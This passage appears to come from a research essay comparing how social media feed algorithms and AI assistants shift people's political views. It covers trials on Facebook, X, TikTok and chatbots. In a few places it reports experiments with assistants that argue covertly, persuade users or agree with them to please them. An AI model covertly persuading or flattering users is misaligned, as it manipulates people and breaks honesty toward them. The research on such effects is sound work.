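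A panel of AI agents that share a slant could be more persuasive than a single assistant. Song and colleagues (2025) found that several agents shifted people's opinions on subjects such as self-driving cars more than one agent did. Lu and colleagues (2024) found that a group of separate agents produced more original ideas than one agent switching between roles. Developers have mostly used automated scores or expert ratings to evaluate systems that give several answers, so it remains unclear whether ordinary users would read them all or just pick the one they like.

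## Experiments on feeds, and how their effects compare

Most randomised trials of feeds test whether changing the posts people see changes their politics. They usually measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Researchers often measure this with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

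### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academics to alter the feeds of people who had agreed to take part. The academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta couldn't block publication.

Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part between October and December, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

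In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the popular idea that feeds polarise people by showing them mostly content from their own side. In a three-month trial with 23,377 participants, Facebook demoted content in the treated group's feeds if it came from friends, pages or groups that shared the user's political leaning. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treated group saw. The share from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, but the share from politically mixed sources rose more.

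The researchers found no effect on any of eight measures, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims. Seven of the estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight measures.

The trial changed people's political reading less than it might seem. Political posts made up 6.9% of the median Facebook user's feed and news 6.7%, so the trial mostly changed which non-political posts people saw. Treated users also interacted with a larger share of the like-minded posts that remained. Most of them had presumably used Facebook for years, so any effect it had on their opinions may have happened before the trial.

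In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham, a former data scientist at Facebook and Twitter, argues that these trials were too small to settle whether social media has polarised Americans. They changed one person's feed for a matter of weeks while that person's friends and family kept theirs. The effect on affective polarisation was below 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a rise of 1.1 across the country over 40 years. Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such a trial measures, or as much as 0.6 standard deviations. But he doubts that social media is mainly responsible for the rise, because polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access.

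### Switching X's algorithm on and off

If a feed's influence lasts, removing the algorithm won't reveal it, so researchers also need to give the algorithm to people who haven't been using it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tested both changes. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the trial, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

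Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. These users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their affective polarisation and party allegiance did not change.

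There was no sign that switching the algorithm off reversed this effect. The views of people who lost the algorithm moved 0.02 in the conservative direction, with a margin of error of about 0.04. A full reversal would have moved them about 0.12 the other way.

The accounts people followed help explain the difference. X's algorithm showed users more conservative posts than the chronological feed did (17.1% against 14.6%) and far fewer posts from news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%). It also showed political activists more often. Some of the people newly given the algorithm began following conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in their chronological feed if they later turned the algorithm off. By the end, the chronological feed of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than that of people who had never switched.

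In this case, a recommender changed what people chose to see afterwards, as the theory of induced preference change predicts. This doesn't show that X's engineers wanted the political shift or that the system gained from it, although users' engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations.

The unequal effects may also come from differences between the people in each group. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest, and perhaps keener to control what they saw, so they may react differently to an algorithm. Reweighting the groups to match on age, education and other recorded characteristics barely changed the results, but Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out differences in personality as a cause.

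The effect also seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved, though the sample was too small to be sure. If so, the feed mostly pushed people further in the direction they already leaned. Persuasive assistants, by contrast, have shifted many people who started out opposed.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Researchers can now re-rank a feed without the platform's help by having participants install a browser extension that intercepts posts before they appear. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this method on X in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the study in November 2025.

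A language model checked every political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence, and counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four. The extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment and added about 11 a day in the other. All 1,256 participants used their normal feed for the first three days. For the next seven, about half the people in each experiment had the altered feed, while the rest kept their normal one as a control group.

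People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. If thermometer scores had a standard deviation of 25 degrees, those effects would be about 0.08 and 0.10 standard deviations. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Removing hostile posts lowered participants' anger while they were scrolling by about 5 points out of 100, but a survey the day after the trial found no lasting difference in emotions. Nobody checked whether the warmer feelings towards the other party lasted beyond that survey.

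Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer trial with 9,386 people, covering Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. They compared the normal feeds with five alternatives:

- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity or compassion.
- One did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
- One replaced political posts with others that broke party stereotypes.
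- One replaced them with posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- One added news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics.

Together, the five lowered affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because participants came to feel less warmly towards their own party. Stray and colleagues consider this similar to Piccardi's 2.11 degrees, but the two figures aren't quite equivalent because Piccardi measured only feelings about the other party.

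The result could also be due to chance. The team tested ten main outcomes, and even if the alternative feeds had no effect, at least one of ten independent tests would pass the usual threshold for significance about 40% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation because the effect is in the same direction as Piccardi's. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* also makes chance less likely, since it describes an experiment that found advantages over ranking by engagement.

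Stray's six-month trial of altered feeds had no larger effect on people than Piccardi's one-week trial. This is weak evidence against the idea that small weekly effects accumulate, because the two trials changed different things. Stray's extension also worked only on computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones.

The news-adding feed reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, the largest drop of the five, but its users reported a worse experience (−0.068). A platform that chose between the feeds by user ratings would probably have dropped it. On X, the alternatives overall increased active use by 0.32 minutes a day, so a platform that looked only at time spent would have reached a different conclusion.

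### Short videos and values

TikTok chooses most of what its users see, so a trial there should be a better test of a recommender's power than one on a network of friends. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of the app and had about 8,600 Americans use it for four minutes. Some feeds contained real videos by influencers who praise China, some contained videos from Chinese state media, and some contained only unrelated entertainment. A fifth of the participants had to watch every video, while the others could skip as they would on TikTok.

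The influencers' videos made people view China more favourably, including its economy and political system. State media had the opposite effect, although the researchers had predicted that both would help China's image. The most effective videos generally presented China's economy as advanced.

A feed can't write an argument for one viewer, but it can draw on thousands of people competing to make something others will watch, so its lack of a writer may matter less than it seems. About a tenth of the influencers' 3,321 videos had reached 2.5 million views. Still, pro-China videos are a tiny part of what TikTok shows, and participants answered the questions right after watching, so the experiment didn't measure whether the attitude lasted. *Social Media Viewership Experiment* (Noy and Rao, 2026), a newer trial, also randomises a feed of TikTok videos, but it mainly measures engagement with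 each video.

Nearly all of this work leaves out values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire to measure the values of 141 X users, then asked them which of two feeds contained more content reflecting one of their top values. This tests whether people recognise a value in a feed, not whether the feed changes how strongly they hold it.

Piccardi and colleagues asked participants about their personal values in the first survey but not in the final one. Repeating those questions would have shown whether a week of seeing more or fewer hostile posts affected participants' values as well as their feelings about a political party.

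Gauthier and colleagues' participants ranked policy areas by importance, which is a little like ranking values. Switching the algorithm on shifted that ranking by 0.11 standard deviations. But a person can rank crime higher because they now believe there is more of it, without caring more about security.

### Feeds and assistants side by side

The table compares these trials with the main assistant experiments. Effects are absolute values in standard deviations. An asterisk marks an estimate that assumes a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, and a dash means there is no later figure.

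| Study | What differed | Exposure | Outcome | Effect | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Feeds** | | | | | |
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological or usual feed | 3 months | Political attitudes | None detected | – |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third fewer posts from like-minded sources | 3 months | Eight political measures | 0.03 or less on seven | – |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts | 7 days | Warmth towards the other party | 0.08 and 0.10* | – |
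| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm on or off, for people new to it | 7 weeks | Views on policy and news | 0.12 | No reversal in existing users who switched off |
| Stray and colleagues | Alternative or usual ranking | Up to 6 months | Affective polarisation | 0.03 | – |
| **Assistants** | | | | | |
| Velez and colleagues | Covertly arguing or ordinary chatbot | 8 weeks | One economic policy | 0.03 | – |
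| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive conversation | One sitting | The same policy | 0.36 | – |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Persuasive conversation or control | 9 minutes | Political issues | 0.38* | 36–42% left after a month (GPT-4o) |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreeable or neutral assistant | 12 conversations in 3 weeks | Taking problems to AI instead of friends | 0.19 | – |
| Cheng and colleagues | Approving or disapproving assistant | Eight rounds | Feeling in the right | 0.6 | – |
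| Rahman and colleagues | Neutral conversation or fixed text | Up to 10 minutes | Value priorities | 0.37–0.51 | Nearly gone by the next task |
| Lyu and colleagues | Assistants arguing from opposite moral theories | 20 dilemmas | Moral leanings | 0.90–0.98 | 0.53–0.73 after two weeks |

Trial design accounts for much of the gap in the table, where assistants appear several times as powerful as feeds.

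In most of the assistant experiments, people had agreed to discuss a subject and gave it their full attention, whereas participants in the feed trials scrolled past the relevant posts on the way to something else. The median participant in Piccardi's trial spent 19 minutes a day on X, or 134 minutes over the treated week. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of the average feed, and the extension removed about 91% of them. If each post took equally long to read, the treatment removed roughly 13 minutes of reading over the week.

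If Velez's open conversation took about ten minutes, it moved people five or six times as far per minute as the missing posts did. Dividing Piccardi's effect by all the time spent on X would raise the ratio to nearly 60, mostly because so little of the feed had changed.

The choice of outcome matters at least as much. Gauthier and colleagues measured several outcomes in the same people and found that views on current issues changed but party allegiance and polarisation did not. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deeper political identities may need much longer than a few weeks to change. Facebook's trials and Stray's concentrated on such hard-to-change outcomes, whereas the assistant experiments often asked about a single policy or a single quarrel. Facebook's researchers might have found larger effects if they had asked about a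 minor economic policy that the altered feed covered.

The comparison groups differ as well. Feed trials nearly always compare one feed with another, so the result leaves out any influence the two share. Hackenburg's participants either heard a persuasive argument or didn't. A closer equivalent for feeds is a trial in which people leave a platform. Gauthier and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarised, by about 0.16 standard deviations after four weeks, which is well above the effect of any re-ranking. But those people also lost the groups, the messages from friends and the habit of checking.

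The trials by Cheng, Lyu and Ibrahim each compared two assistants. Cheng and Lyu chose versions that pushed users in opposite directions, which makes for a large difference. Ibrahim's agreeable and neutral assistants were more alike, so the effect was smaller.

### Weeks of ordinary use

People use feeds and chatbots for months, so the fairest comparison is between weeks of ordinary use of each. The closest available comparison is between Gauthier's study of seven weeks with X's algorithm (an effect of 0.12) and Velez's study of eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly (0.03). The feed had the larger effect, even though only the chatbot had been instructed to persuade.

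The difference of 0.09 has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so the two effects could be equal. But the two estimates do rule out the large advantage for assistants that the short experiments seem to show. There is no sign that an assistant shifts people's political opinions more than a feed does over a period of weeks.

Exposure probably explains much of this. About half of the posts in participants' X feeds were political, compared with about 0.5% of American Claude conversations. X also shows users political posts unprompted, while Velez's chatbot discussed politics only when the user raised it. The comparison might differ for a personal question such as the job-seeker's, but none of the feed trials measured anything like that.

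Even these two studies don't quite compare ordinary use of chatbots and feeds. Velez and colleagues measured what covert argument added to a normal chatbot, so their result excludes any influence the normal chatbot had by itself. Gauthier's figure comes from one platform in one summer, under an owner with strong political views. Using Facebook's chronological feed trial instead would have given a figure near zero.

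None of these experiments randomly assigned people to a feed or an assistant. A trial could pay people to spend half an hour a day with one or the other for eight weeks, leave a third group with neither, and ask everyone the same questions about policies, personal decisions and values. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09, it would need about 2,000 people in each group, or 6,000 in all. Stray and colleagues recruited more than that for a longer and more awkward experiment. It would be harder to stop people from using the other product in their own time.

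### When one product is both

Feeds and assistants are also becoming harder to separate because the products are merging. X users who never open Grok still come across its replies as posts in their feeds. Researchers comparing X with an assistant in a trial would have to decide whether to count those replies as part of the feed or the assistant.

Language models can also choose which posts a feed shows. In Stray's trial, a model judged whether the average Republican and the average Democrat would both find a post valuable, and the feed changed based on its judgments. Such a ranker can act on what a post means, whereas older rankers mostly predicted clicks and replies. Researchers used this to reduce hostility, but a company could give the same kind of model any other instruction.

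Assistants are taking on features of feeds. They suggest what to talk about next, and ChatGPT users have become more likely to follow those suggestions. Some providers are adding advertising and product recommendations to their assistants. A provider that earns money from advertisements gains when people stay longer, so it has the same reason as feed companies to train for long-run engagement.

A company with both a feed and an assistant could show someone a post about a policy, offer a button for asking the assistant about it, and write the answer. Velez's chatbot had to wait for the user to mention a policy.
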